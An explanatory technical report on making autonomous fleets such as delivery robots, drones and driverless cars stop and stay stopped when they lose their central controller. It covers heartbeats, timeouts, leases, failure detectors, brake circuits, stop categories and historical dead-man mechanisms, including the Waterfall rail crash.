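# Designing autonomous fleets to fail inert when central control is lost

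## What does it mean for a fleet to fail inert?

In this report, a fleet is a group of machines or software agents that take their tasks, or their permission to act, from a common controller, which may be a person, a ground station or a server. Drones, driverless taxis and programs that carry out tasks on a company's computers commonly work this way. A fleet fails inert if each member, after a failure, stops acting and stays harmless until someone deliberately restarts it. Losing the controller raises the hardest questions, because the members may still work perfectly with nobody in charge of them.

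One example is the sidewalk delivery robot, a small wheeled vehicle that carries a meal from a restaurant to a customer. A server gives it orders, and a remote operator helps when it gets stuck. Serve Robotics, an American company that runs such robots, told investors in its annual report for 2024 that they can drive on some sidewalks with no human watching, which lets one operator handle several deliveries at once. It also wrote that data networks for remote supervision "frequently fail, slow down or get interrupted". The company has a commercial reason to emphasize this, since it advertises robots that need less supervision than its rivals' do, but the claim is consistent with the everyday experience of using a phone in a city.

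A robot can detect an interruption only if something regular stops, so engineers have the server send a heartbeat, a short message at fixed intervals which shows that the server is running and the robot may still act. Suppose the server sends one every second. Each heartbeat resets a timer on the robot to zero. If the timer reaches a limit called the timeout, say five seconds, the robot treats control as lost, a state engineers call lost link.

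A lost link means only that the robot has stopped receiving the server's signal. The server may have crashed, or it may be running normally while the robot sits in an underpass or someone jams the signal with noise. The robot can't tell these causes apart, so its designers have to choose one response in advance for all of them, even though they would call for quite different responses if it could.

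Failing inert also means staying stopped until someone deliberately restarts the machine. Many machines only pause when control is lost and resume when it returns. A robot that halts in the underpass and moves off again at the first new heartbeat signal has not failed inert in the strict sense. The difference matters to a passer-by who has bent down to move the robot, and to an owner who does not yet know why contact was lost.

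### Kill switches and dead-man mechanisms

A kill switch stops a machine when it receives a command to stop. On a factory press, the command travels down a few feet of wire, but on a delivery robot it has to cross the same mobile network as everything else and won't arrive if that network is down. Someone also has to notice that something is wrong before sending the command.

A dead-man mechanism lets a machine run only while an expected signal or action continues, so it errs toward stopping when the link fails, whereas a kill switch errs toward letting the machine run. Suppose a robot loses its link as it heads for a flight of steps. If it has only a kill switch, the operator presses the button and nothing happens. If it has a dead-man timer, it begins to brake within five seconds, whether or not anybody is watching. But the timer would also stop the robot needlessly if the link broke on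 an empty sidewalk, where a robot with only a kill switch would go on to deliver the meal.

A controller can use a dead-man mechanism as a kill switch by withholding the heartbeat. For example, every walk-behind mower sold in the United States since 1982 has a control that the user must keep holding, and the blades must stop within three seconds of its release, so the user can stop mowing by letting go. A kill switch cannot replace a dead-man mechanism, because it does nothing unless it receives a command. However, a withheld heartbeat takes effect only after the timeout has run, whereas a stop command that gets through acts at once, so there is a case for fitting both.

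The idea took its familiar form on the railways. A steam locomotive carried a fireman who could almost always stop the train if the engineer could not, but on the new electric lines one person could drive alone. *The New York Subway Instruction Car* (*Scientific American*, 1904) describes the safeguard that trainee drivers learned to use on New York's new subway. If the driver let go of the controller handle while the train was running, the current cut out immediately and the emergency brakes came on. The operating company said that this was a recent invention and that its trains were the first to use it in regular service. The New York Transit Museum's *Transit Innovator* credits the Black American inventor Granville T. Woods (1856–1910) with designing and patenting a "dead man's handle", but it is unclear whether the subway's handle derived from his patent.

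A heartbeat from the server is like a train driver's hand on a dead man's handle, and the robot's timer is like the spring that pushes the handle up when the driver lets go. But the hand is a continuous signal, so the system detects its release immediately, whereas heartbeats come at intervals, so a robot has to wait before it can treat silence as a loss of control. Each handle also stopped only one train, while a server that goes silent stops every robot that depends on it.

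### Four responses to failure

Failing inert is one of four responses to failure that designers commonly distinguish. Serve's robots, for example, have mechanical brakes that the company says bring them to a full stop whenever the battery, electronics or computer fails. Serve also says that some competitors rely on electronic brakes, which can become ineffective in those same failures. A land mine that goes dead when its battery runs down also fails inert, even though it has no control link to lose.

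To fail operational is to keep working after a failure, perhaps with reduced functions. Many spacecraft carry a timer that, like the robot's, restarts with every valid command, in their case from Earth. When the timer runs out, the craft works through a set sequence of steps, such as switching to a backup receiver, until a command gets through, instead of shutting down. Voyager 2 recovered from a receiver failure this way. A space probe that went inert when its receiver failed would stay inert for good, because nobody could walk up and restart it as they can a delivery robot.

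A third response is to fall back to a safe manoeuvre, which is what regulators expect of driverless cars. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt* defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a person or the automated system may bring the vehicle when a trip cannot or should not continue. This end state looks like failing inert, but a car in moving traffic has to keep steering and watching the road until it finds somewhere to stop, so much of its equipment must survive the failure. The effect of losing the link depends on what the remote person does. The California rules distinguish a remote driver, who brakes and steers in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives advice or new goals to a car that drives itself. A car that loses its assistant can still drive and pull over, but one that loses its remote driver also loses whatever part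 of the driving that person was doing.

Delivery robots face a small version of the same problem. *Personal delivery device operation*, a section of the Code of the District of Columbia, requires a robot to alert its operator if communication fails, and the operator must then take direct control. If the operator cannot, the robot must come safely to a stop off the roadway. The second provision will probably apply more often, because an operator can hardly take control over a link that has just failed. Since the robot must stop off the roadway, it cannot always fail inert by stopping immediately. If it is halfway over a crosswalk, it must first finish crossing or turn back.

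The last response is to fail deadly, which means to act because contact has been lost. The standard example is Perimeter, a Soviet nuclear command system that Western writers often call the Dead Hand. *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2009) relays a *Wired* report of an alleged doomsday system that was still in operation. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers*, written for the RAND Corporation, describes the Dead Hand as automation that permits a launch with no national leader overseeing it or giving orders at the time.

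Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives a more detailed and less sensational account. If the Soviet leadership suspected an attack, it would first have sent a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order but did not launch anything. This command also authorised a reserve command post to issue the launch order itself if it confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post had been lost. Perimeter was one way of delivering the order, using command missiles that could reach individual silos directly. In the 1980s, officials discussed a mode that Podvig identifies with the Dead Hand, in which the reserve post would launch automatically once the conditions were met. Soviet documents show that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never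 operated in that mode. It is not known how much discretion the officers at the reserve post had.

The difference matters because Barrett counts a false indication of attack from the Dead Hand among three scenarios that could end in an inadvertent nuclear war. Podvig cites Soviet documents as evidence that the automatic mode never ran. If his account is right, Perimeter was fail deadly in a weaker sense than the nickname implies, because silence from Moscow was only one of the conditions, and it passed the decision to other people. This is still the opposite of the delivery robot's arrangement, since the permission to act would have stayed in force after the people who gave it had died.

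### Missed stops and false stops

Any stop mechanism can fail to stop a machine that should have stopped (a missed stop) or stop it when nothing dangerous has happened (a false stop). With a simple timer, reducing the risk of one increases the risk of the other. A longer timeout lets the robot keep working through brief gaps in coverage, but it also lets the robot run longer after control has really been lost.

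False stops have happened for as long as the dead man's handle has existed. The Lyttelton Times (1920), a New Zealand newspaper, reprinted an account from *The Times* of volunteers who had driven London tube trains during a railway strike. The spring under the knob was so strong that it released if the driver's hand relaxed even slightly, and more than one volunteer let the "dead man" up by mistake. The train stopped with a jerk that threw people out of their seats, and it could not start again until the pumps had restored the air pressure.

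One missed stop occurred in 2003, when the driver of a train near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack at the controls. His slumped body kept the dead-man pedal down, and the train derailed at high speed on a curve, killing seven people, including him. The pedal could detect weight but not whether the driver was conscious. Many railways now also use a vigilance device, which requires the driver to release and press the pedal at intervals, something a slumped body cannot do. A server's heartbeat can fail in the same way as the pedal. If the small program that sends it keeps running after the rest of the server has failed, the robots continue to receive permission to operate even though the server is no longer controlling them.

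How much harm a missed stop or a false stop does depends on the machine. The District of Columbia limits delivery robots to 10 miles an hour and to less than 50 pounds without cargo, and Serve estimates that a car has more than a thousand times the kinetic energy of a robot, so a robot that misses a stop will usually do modest harm. A false stop is even less serious, but if the robot stops on somebody else's property, the District gives its owner 24 hours to remove it.

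Fleet size affects both drawbacks, mainly through faults that the machines share. If 1,000 robots each stop falsely once in 1,000 days through some fault of their own, an average of one robot stops each day, and six or more stop on the same day about once every four or five years. One person with a van can collect them. If the robots have no faults of their own but their common server fails once in 1,000 days, the average number of false stops is the same, but they all happen on one day. Unless the owner can restart the robots remotely, the person with the van then has 24 hours to collect all 1,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, one fault that disables many machines, or a machine and its backup, at the same time. Streets can fill with stopped machines in much the same way when the machines all meet the same problem at once. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo's driverless cars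 stopped at dead traffic lights during a San Francisco power cut.

Missed stops multiply in the same way. A worn brake affects one robot, but a bug that keeps the timer from running out is in every copy of the software, so no robot in the fleet will stop when it should. A dead-man mechanism also doesn't protect against a bad order that arrives over a working link. In *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), ABC7 Los Angeles reported a harmless case in which several Coco robots rerouted simultaneously as they left their station in the morning and blocked the sidewalk. Coco blamed a deployment error and apologised.

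No choice of timeout will settle the dispute over whether robots should depend on a central controller. Dependence limits what a robot can do after it loses contact. At 10 miles an hour with a five-second timeout, it covers about 70 feet plus its braking distance, then becomes an obstacle; without the timeout, it could keep going until its battery ran out. The same limit applies if a thief carries the robot out of range, or if its owner goes out of business and switches off the server. Defenders of dependence think this limit is worth many needless stops. Opponents reply that it exists only because the whole fleet needs one server, so an outage, a jammer or whoever controls the switch can halt every robot. Serve leans towards the opponents' view, at least on collisions. It considers safety that relies on fallible people and networks inadequate, and puts its safeguards on the robot. But a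 robot that can avoid pedestrians by itself may still be one that nobody can call back. The better choice depends on how much harm one uncontrolled robot can do compared with the harm from stopping the whole fleet, and both are small for robots that deliver dinners.

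## How does a machine know that it has lost its controller?

A delivery robot can monitor its server only through the messages that arrive and the time since the last one, so it has to infer a loss of control from silence, and it will sometimes be wrong. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the 1980s, mostly for computers that monitor one another over a network, and much of what they found applies to robots.

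### From heartbeat to timeout

Suppose again that the server sends a heartbeat every second and the robot's timeout is five seconds. The server numbers each heartbeat and adds a short code computed with a secret key. The robot first checks the code, because otherwise anyone with a suitable transmitter could keep it running with forged heartbeats. It then checks the number. If heartbeat 100 arrives after heartbeat 103, it was either delayed or recorded and replayed, so it isn't evidence that the server is running now. Only a heartbeat that passes both checks resets the timer, and after five seconds without one the robot begins to stop. Drone autopilots work in much the same way.

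In the usual version of this scheme, the timer starts when a heartbeat arrives. Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, point out that the robot's reaction time then depends on the longest delay in the network. Suppose congestion makes every heartbeat eight seconds late. The heartbeats still arrive once a second, so the timer never runs out. If the server crashes, the robot keeps receiving old heartbeats for eight seconds, then carries on for another five until the timer runs out, 13 seconds in all. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) reports that a similar backlog of data could build up in a vehicle's modem when it switched base stations, although this data was leaving the vehicle, whereas heartbeats travel towards it.

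Chen and colleagues instead start the time limit when the server sends the heartbeat. A heartbeat sent at noon might stay fresh until five seconds past noon, however late it arrives, and the robot runs only while it holds a fresh one. If the server crashes, the robot begins to stop within five seconds, even if the network delays or drops messages. They also prove that no other scheme with the same heartbeat rate and limit on detection time is correct more of the time.

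The robot and the server need synchronized clocks, which satellite navigation can provide. Another version does not need them because it uses the arrival times of earlier heartbeats to estimate when the next one should arrive. According to *Quality of Service of Failure Detectors in the Presence of Loss Bursts* (Sotoma and Madeira, 2003), as few as 30 past heartbeats give a good enough estimate. But a delay that affects every heartbeat equally becomes part of the estimate, so this version would not detect the eight-second queue.

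### Why silence is ambiguous

Even with better timing, the robot cannot determine why the heartbeats have stopped. The server may have crashed, or the link may be broken or just slow. Waiting longer helps only if the link is slow, and unless there is some limit on the delay, no wait is long enough to rule out a slow link.

Earlier researchers had proved that if messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that a group of computers will agree on a decision when even one of them may crash, mainly because the others cannot tell a crashed computer from one that is only "very slow". In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg (1996) therefore accept detectors that make mistakes and ask how good a detector has to be. They judge it on completeness, which means that it eventually suspects every computer that has crashed, and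 on accuracy, which limits its suspicions of computers that have not. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a robot could avoid missing a server crash by never leaving the depot, or avoid false stops by ignoring its timer.

Chandra and Toueg proved that a fairly poor failure detector is enough for computers to reach agreement, as long as most of them keep working. The detector can keep making mistakes forever, provided that each crashed computer is eventually suspected permanently by some working computer, and that at least one working computer is eventually no longer suspected by any other. One simple way to build such a detector is to lengthen the timeout after every false suspicion.

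This tolerance does not carry over to a fleet that fails inert. In Chandra and Toueg's scheme, a computer under false suspicion keeps working, so a mistake only causes delay. They contrast this with Isis, a software toolkit that forced any suspected computer to shut down. Isis had to use long timeouts, more than ten seconds in the version then current, because each mistake removed a working computer and too many could bring down the whole system. In a fleet that fails inert, every mistake also stops a working robot. The fleet cannot safely lengthen the timeout after each mistake, because the timeout also limits how far a robot can travel without control. A robot that spent its mornings among tall buildings that blocked its signal would end up with a very long timeout, regardless of how much harm it could do.

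### Permissions that expire

The server likewise cannot tell whether a silent robot has stopped or is still driving with a broken radio. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, solved a version of this problem for workstations that kept copies of files from a shared server. The file server could not let anyone change a file while a workstation was relying on the old copy, but it also could not wait forever for a crashed workstation to answer. Each copy therefore came with a lease, a right to rely on it for a limited time, such as ten seconds. Before changing a file, the server asked every leaseholder for approval. If one did not answer, the server made the change once that lease ran out.

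If a robot's permission to move expires at a fixed time, the server can determine when it has ended even after losing contact with the robot. Some credentials for AI agents work on the same principle. Suppose the server permits a robot to drive until ten seconds past noon and then loses contact with it. After that time, the robot no longer has permission to move, and the server can send a technician to pick it up without waiting for a reply. An ordinary timer that restarts with each heartbeat does not allow this, because the server cannot determine which heartbeat was the last to get through or how late it arrived. A heartbeat with a fixed expiry time does allow it, and is in effect a lease that the server renews every second.

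If the robot's clock runs slow, or the server's runs fast, the technician may bend down to a robot that still has permission to drive by its own clock. The opposite errors are safer. They only caused extra messages on Gray and Cheriton's file server, though on a robot they would also cause some false stops. At a minimum, the scheme needs a known limit on how quickly the two clocks can drift apart. The server can then grant a duration rather than an expiry time. If the robot counts from the moment it asked for the renewal, a slow reply shortens its permission instead of extending it. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by less than a thousandth of a second in ten seconds, so a small safety margin is enough. But if the robot's computer freezes, its timer stops and its permission never runs out. The server can calculate when the permission should have ended, but it can't confirm that the robot has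 stopped, because a robot with a frozen timer or failed brakes may still be moving.

Short leases reduce the wait after a server crash. A restarted server may have no record of the leases it granted, so the simplest safe course is to wait as long as the longest of them could last. On the file system that Gray and Cheriton studied, ten-second leases put the server's total load within 5 percent of what it would have been with leases that never expired, so longer leases would have reduced it only slightly. On a mobile network, however, a brief gap in coverage can stop a robot if its lease is short.

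### Choosing a timeout

A textbook calculation shows how the timeout affects false stops. Suppose the server sends one heartbeat a second, the network loses each independently with probability 0.05, and a machine stops after *n* losses in a row. A false stop requires one heartbeat to arrive and the next *n* to be lost, so the chance of a false stop in any given second is 0.95 × 0.05ⁿ. Multiplying by 3,600 gives the hourly rate. For *n* = 5, this is about 0.0011 false stops per machine-hour, or about one an hour in a fleet of 1,000. Chen and colleagues' general formula gives the same answer when delays are negligible.

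The table applies this to a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that run 24 hours a day at 13 metres a second, or about 29 miles an hour. The last column gives how far a vehicle can travel between losing its controller and starting to brake.

| Losses in a row before a stop | False stops across the fleet | Distance before braking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 430 an hour | 39 m |
| 5 | about 1 an hour | 65 m |
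| 7 | about 1 every 16 days | 91 m |
| 10 | about 1 every 340 years | 130 m |

Each extra second of waiting makes false stops 20 times rarer but adds 13 metres of uncontrolled driving. Stopping after ten losses instead of five makes false stops negligible but doubles the wait. On these figures, seven looks better than either, since hardly any owner would accept the extra 39 metres that come with waiting for ten to avoid two false stops a month.

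The right timeout also depends on how much harm a false stop could do. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) simulated a remotely driven car that braked to a standstill as soon as it lost its connection, with a human driver close behind. They ran about 186,000 starting situations based on recorded city traffic and found high rates of rear-end collision. They meant to show that such crashes are plausible, not to estimate how often they would happen. Still, the results mean that a short timeout is not automatically the cautious choice.

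Chen and colleagues start from a target and work back to a design. Their detector must notice a crash within 30 seconds, make at most one mistake a month on average and correct it within a minute. If the network loses 1 percent of messages and delays the rest by 0.02 seconds on average, one heartbeat about every ten seconds is enough, because three in a row would have to go missing or arrive late to cause a mistake. Two of these targets need rethinking for a fleet. One mistake a month per machine is about 33 a day among 1,000 machines, and a machine that fails inert has to wait for someone to restart it, which may take far longer than a minute.

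### When losses come together

All this arithmetic assumes that each loss is independent of the last. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this holds in practice only if the heartbeats are far enough apart. Sotoma and Madeira object that bursts of losses are very common on long-distance networks, and that a detector designed around the average loss rate alone ignores them. In their simulations, adding burst lengths to the calculation improved the results when losses were bursty and made little difference otherwise.

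Nielsen, Leyva-Mayorga and Popovski (2019), in *Reliability and Error Burst Length Analysis of Wireless Multi-Connectivity*, show that two networks with similar average failure rates can fail for different lengths of time. They sent a small packet every tenth of a second over 4G and over Wi-Fi on a Danish campus, and counted any packet that took longer than 38 milliseconds as a failure. About 5 percent of packets failed on each network. They fitted the results to a standard model in which a link alternates between a good state, where every packet arrives in time, and a bad state, where none does. In the fitted model, a bad spell lasted about one packet on Wi-Fi but nearly four on 4G.

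False stops are far more common in the textbook example if heartbeats fail in this way. If the average loss stays at 5 percent but losses come in spells that last four heartbeats on average, the network still loses 180 heartbeats an hour, now in about 45 spells. Roughly a third of these last for five heartbeats or more, so each machine makes about 14 false stops an hour instead of 0.0011. Waiting for ten losses instead of five reduces this only to about three an hour. Doubling the wait therefore makes false stops about four times rarer, compared with about three million times rarer in the original example.

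The bad spells that Nielsen and colleagues measured on 4G lasted less than half a second and would seldom have blocked two heartbeats sent a second apart, so these figures are not predictions for 4G. But in the drive tests of *Towards Reliable Connectivity* (2025), a car lost one of its satellite links for more than 20 seconds after turning a corner, which would have stopped it under any timeout in the table. Bad spells may also be less regular than the two-state model implies. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service* (2026), a study of remote surgery, uses a distribution in which the longer a burst has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. If real gaps behave like this, each extra second of waiting prevents fewer false stops than the one before.

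Engineers can also miss the problem in testing. Netem, a common Linux tool for imitating poor networks, has a setting meant to make losses cluster. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026) ran the tool's formula ten million times at a nominal 5 percent loss with mild clustering, and the formula dropped only 0.71 percent of messages. At a nominal 0.1 percent with slightly more clustering, it dropped none. A timeout that passes such a test may have been exposed to hardly any losses.

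Sending every heartbeat twice over the same link is of limited help, because one bad spell tends to block both copies. In *AgentComm-Bench* (2026), a test of cooperating robots, duplicate messages still improved performance when losses came in bursts, but by less than when losses were independent. Sending the second copy through a different network operator is more promising. *Experimental Evaluation of Multi-Connectivity Strategies for Reliable Low-Latency Uplink Communications* (Alvarez-Merino, Ramirez-Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which a car with two 5G connections drove around a rural loop in Denmark. In one test, 0.9 percent of packets on one network and 4.7 percent on the other failed to reach the server within ten seconds, but both copies of the same packet failed only 0.004 percent of the time. That is lower than the rate expected if the two networks failed independently,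 which is somewhat surprising because rural operators often share masts, though the result comes from a single route of about 13 kilometres.

None of this helps when all the machines lose contact with their controller at once. *The NetMob23 Dataset* (2023) records a day in May 2019 when a nationwide fault cut traffic across the French operator Orange's network. A second operator would have covered that failure, but might not cover a storm, flood or earthquake. *On the resilience of cellular networks* (2023) treats these disasters separately from isolated faults because they can disable every mast in an area. Both connections also lead to the same server. A review of *Leases* on the site emptysqua.re notes that Gray and Cheriton's file server was a single point of failure, and a fleet's server may be one too. If it goes down for an hour, a ten-second timeout only stops the fleet five seconds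 later than a five-second one. To keep driving through the outage, the vehicles would need a timeout of more than an hour, and each could cover about 47 kilometres in that time with nobody in control. No choice of timeout solves this, so protection has to come from backup servers and networks, or from machines that can do something safer than stop where they are.

### What a heartbeat should prove

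So far the errors have mostly been false stops. The opposite error, a missed stop, can occur when the program that sends the heartbeats keeps running after the rest of the server has failed. Robot makers already deal with a similar problem inside their machines. Clearpath Robotics' *Watchdogs*, a page from the manual for its outdoor vehicles, lists separate monitors for whether a device is communicating, sending heartbeats and delivering data. A satellite-navigation receiver, for example, may keep sending heartbeats under a roof where it cannot work out its position. Another monitor counts the points that a laser scanner returns, mainly to detect when a customer has left the protective cover on. Wimble Robotics' *Hardware Watchdogs and Heartbeats*, a short hobbyist guide, gives the rule that heartbeats should reflect "real system health, not mere process existence". It also recommends testing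 this by killing processes and cutting communications.

For a fleet's server, this means sending a heartbeat only if the parts that matter have recently done real work. The route planner might have to produce a valid route for a test journey, and the operator's screen might have to confirm that it is showing new pictures. The server should also check that it is receiving the robot's messages, because a link can fail in only one direction. On another of the Danish rural drives, 30.9 percent of the packets the car sent over one network failed to reach the server within ten seconds, while 99 percent of the server's replies took less than 0.14 seconds. The server replied only to packets that had reached it, so the drive did not test the return direction when the car's packets were not arriving. But a vehicle on such a link could plausibly keep receiving heartbeats while its operator looked at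 a frozen picture.

Every added check is also another way to stop a healthy fleet. If a server runs ten checks and each fails by mistake once a year, the whole fleet will stop needlessly about ten times a year. This is a reason to keep the checks on the server itself few and simple, and to let a check on one robot, such as whether its video is arriving, withhold only that robot's heartbeat.

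## How is a stop mechanism built to work when everything else has failed?

When a delivery robot's timer runs out, only a number in its computer's memory changes. Something still has to cut power to the motors and apply the brakes, even if the computer has frozen, a wire has broken or the battery has died. Factory engineers solved most of this problem decades ago for machines bolted to the floor, and their methods work well for wheeled robots but less well for aircraft.

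### Circuits that stop the machine when they break

As a basic rule, a machine should need power to keep running and none to stop. On many robots, a spring clamps the brake shut and an electromagnet holds it open. If the wire breaks or the battery dies, the magnet loses power and the spring closes the brake. The emergency stop button is a closed switch in the same circuit, and pressing it opens the circuit just as a broken wire would. If the button instead sent a current to apply the brake, a broken wire could go unnoticed until someone pressed the button and nothing happened.

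A stop path that runs through the main computer fails when the computer does. Designers therefore often add a watchdog, a small separate timer circuit that the computer has to reset many times a second. If the computer freezes, the timer runs out and the watchdog opens a relay, an electrically operated switch, in the brake circuit. Without the watchdog, a freeze that also stopped the heartbeat timer would leave the robot driving on an expired permission. But the computer can keep resetting the watchdog after the rest of its software has gone wrong, just as a faulty server can keep sending heartbeats.

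The stop also has to latch, meaning the machine stays stopped after the cause has gone. Otherwise a loose wire that keeps making and breaking contact could repeatedly stop and restart a robot. An emergency stop button stays down until someone releases it, and releasing it allows a restart but doesn't trigger one. According to a manual from ABB, which makes industrial robots, someone must reset the power to the motors after a safety stop before the robot can move.

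Parts of the stop path can fail unnoticed. A power surge can weld a relay's contacts together, and a welded relay works normally until it has to open. Suppose this happens once in ten years on average. If the owner tests the relay once a year, a weld goes undetected for about six months on average, so the robot has no working stop for about one-twentieth of its life. Testing it every morning reduces that to about one part in 7,300. A second relay in series also helps, because either one can break the circuit, but it doesn't protect against a surge that welds both. If one weld in ten happens that way, the pair can be at most ten times as dependable as a single relay.

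### Enabling switches and stop categories

A technician teaching a robot arm a new movement often has to stand within its reach, holding an enabling switch. ABB's manual defines this as a device that allows hazardous movement only while someone holds it in one position, and that never starts the movement itself. On the common three-position type, the permitted position is the middle one, so the arm stops if the technician lets go or squeezes hard. A dead man's handle stops the machine only when it is released, which is a problem because a frightened person may clench a hand instead of opening it.

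How a machine should stop depends partly on what a sudden loss of power would do to it. *Stop Categories*, from the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, summarises the three categories in IEC 60204-1, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for the electrical equipment of machines. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power. A category 2 stop brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

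Category 0 relies on the fewest working parts, but it can be rough. Omron's *Techman Robot Safety Manual* warns that the arm drops slightly after an emergency stop, even though brakes lock every joint, and may pinch the operator. Category 1 is gentler but needs the motors to keep working a little longer. According to the IRC5 robot controller's *Product manual*, the motors brake the arm for about a second before the power goes off. After a category 2 stop, a single faulty command could set the machine moving again, so category 2 doesn't make a machine fail inert. Sensor manufacturer wenglor's glossary entry *Stop Category* rules it out for shutdowns when there is danger. For a drone in flight, category 0 means a crash, and the nearest equivalent to category 1 is a controlled landing.

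### Wireless controls

A broken wire opens a circuit, but a radio link has no circuit to open, so the receiver has to treat a loss of signal like an open circuit. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2017), better known as IEC 62745, sets requirements for wireless controls such as a crane operator's handset. The crane's receiver accepts a message as valid only if it passes error checks and carries the crane's own address. When valid messages stop arriving, whether because of distance, interference or a flat battery, the crane goes into a "passive stop". The operator can also stop the crane by removing the handset's battery, which the standard accepts as a way to end transmission if it needs no tool.

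While the operator is not pressing anything, the handset can send neutral messages, in which every movement command is off. These act as heartbeats and make the restart safer, because after a lost link the receiver must ignore movement commands until a neutral message arrives. If the operator's thumb is still on the lever when the signal returns, the operator has to let go and press again before the crane will move.

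This is stricter than letting a machine resume at the next heartbeat, but it doesn't require anyone to go and inspect the machine. That is reasonable when the operator can see the crane, but would be less so for a server that could send a neutral message and then a movement command to 1,000 robots within a second. The standard covers human-operated controls, so it doesn't settle what a fleet's server should have to do.

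It also guards against noise that happens to look like a command. One way to comply is to show that, when one bit in every 1,000 arrives wrong, the receiver has less than a one in 100 million chance of accepting a corrupted message. A draft second edition, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), goes further by explicitly requiring safety-related wireless controls to provide an automatic stop. Its minimum reliability levels in effect require the stop to survive any single hardware fault. It also adds provisions on cybersecurity threats, including jamming and the replay of recorded signals. The IEC could still change the draft before publication.

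### A kill switch for many drones

The US Army Research Laboratory chose nearly the opposite response to silence for its own drones. *Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System* (Marshall and Everson, 2019) describes the system. The laboratory tests groups of drones at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, where its safety procedure assigned an observer and an operator to every drone. That becomes impractical as the groups grow, and when one drone malfunctions, its operator may not be able to pick it out from the others. The laboratory wanted one person to be able to disable any drone, or all of them, even if the drones' own flight controllers had failed.

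Each drone carries an "air unit" with its own radio, processor and battery. Its only connection to the rest of the drone is a relay on the wire that powers the flight controller, the computer that keeps the drone in the air. On the ground, the operator has a weatherproof box with a switch for each of eight drones, a switch that kills them all and another that revives them. While a kill switch is on, the box repeats the command about seven times a second, so one lost message makes little difference.

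The box also sends a heartbeat at the same rate, and each air unit replies with its number. If a drone has not replied after 15 heartbeats, or a little over two seconds, its light on the box goes out. The drone flies on, because the relay stays closed if the air unit loses contact or power. This is therefore a kill switch with no dead-man mechanism, and the heartbeat only informs the operator.

Marshall and Everson designed it this way so that a fault in the safety equipment would not bring down a healthy drone, which makes sense when every false stop means a crash. The drawback is that the switch cannot stop a drone that has flown out of radio range, which is one form of the "fly away" the laboratory was trying to prevent. The ground box runs on mains electricity, so a power cut at the site could disable the switch for all eight drones at once. The latch also depends on power. If a killed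 drone's air unit lost its battery in the crash, the relay would close and the flight controller would restart, although with the motors disarmed.

In a bench test, all eight air units responded to a kill command within a fraction of a second. Marshall and Everson then went to an open field, fitted one air unit to a drone seven metres away, and spun up its rotors while it stayed on the ground. The flight controller lost power almost at once, but the rotors kept turning for about 2.5 seconds because the circuits that drive the motors had a separate power supply. The box's "kill confirmed" light would not have shown this delay, because the air unit sends its confirmation as soon as it has commanded the relay to open, without checking whether anything has stopped.

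For the range test, the testers put an air unit in a truck and drove it to the far end of the field, 664 metres away. The heartbeat dropped out several times, for less than a few seconds each time, until they turned the antenna. The kill command also worked at that distance. The radio's specification gives a range of 28 kilometres, but the tests did not come close to that distance.

The radios were the weakest part. They crashed if 21 messages of 19 bytes arrived at once, and had to be switched off and on again. Marshall and Everson reduced the risk by cutting every message to a single byte, which leaves no room for a secret-key code. Even then, the box might receive only four of eight simultaneous replies. They recommend a different radio for larger groups, and a "soft kill" that would let a drone make a controlled landing. They say they had not tested, among other things, the system's range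 in the air or how any particular drone would respond to a kill in flight.

### Monitors outside the main computer

The Army's switch works only if somebody notices the problem and acts, but a safety monitor can act without a person. Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Safety for UGVs* describes one for unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs). The monitor slows or stops the vehicle if the vehicle breaks a safety rule, such as keeping a minimum distance from people. The rules can vary with the vehicle's mission and with how close people are. The institute describes the monitor as completely independent of the vehicle's other systems and says the Autonomous Platform Demonstrator was the first vehicle to use it.

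Independence makes the monitor easier to test, because engineers can check a short list of rules without checking all the software that drives the vehicle. They also don't have to repeat the whole safety case whenever that software changes. *Ensuring Safe Control of Automated/Autonomous Ground Vehicles* (Underhill, Delecki and Sullivan, 2025) presents an approach that is also intended to keep off-road vehicles safe while developers make rapid changes. These vehicles often run a lot of open-source software and work among people.

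A separate monitor gives more protection the less it shares with the main computer. A monitor that keeps a vehicle away from people has to detect them. If it uses the same camera as the main computer, mud on the lens could keep both from detecting a person, and the monitor would not stop the vehicle. Separate sensors reduce that risk but add cost, and their readings may conflict with those of the main sensors and cause false stops.

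### The pedal at Waterfall

In 2003, a train crashed near Waterfall after its driver collapsed and its dead-man system did not stop it. Investigators tested the system's parts after the accident and found that they worked as designed. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* explains why the system still did not stop the train.

The pedal resembled a three-position enabling switch. The driver had to hold it in a central position, and too much or too little pressure would cut the power and apply the emergency brakes. On the trains investigators measured, setting the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons. Nobody had specified a minimum holding force, and once set, the pedal stayed in position until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, roughly the weight of a 4 to 5.5 kg object.

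The driver had weighed about 118 kilograms. The investigators asked three police volunteers of the same height and weight to pretend to collapse in a simulator, and repeated some of the scenarios on a real train. They found that a person weighing more than 110 kilograms, with both feet forward on the pedal, could hold it in place with the weight of their legs alone.

An instructor had warned the operator, the State Rail Authority, more than 14 years earlier. In November 1988, the year the trains entered service, the instructor reported that the weight of their own legs would hold the pedal. The manufacturer replied in 1990 that it could not reproduce the problem, then wrote in 1991 that the problem was theoretically possible with a driver weighing more than 115 kilograms. Letters, studies and risk assessments followed, but nobody corrected the fault.

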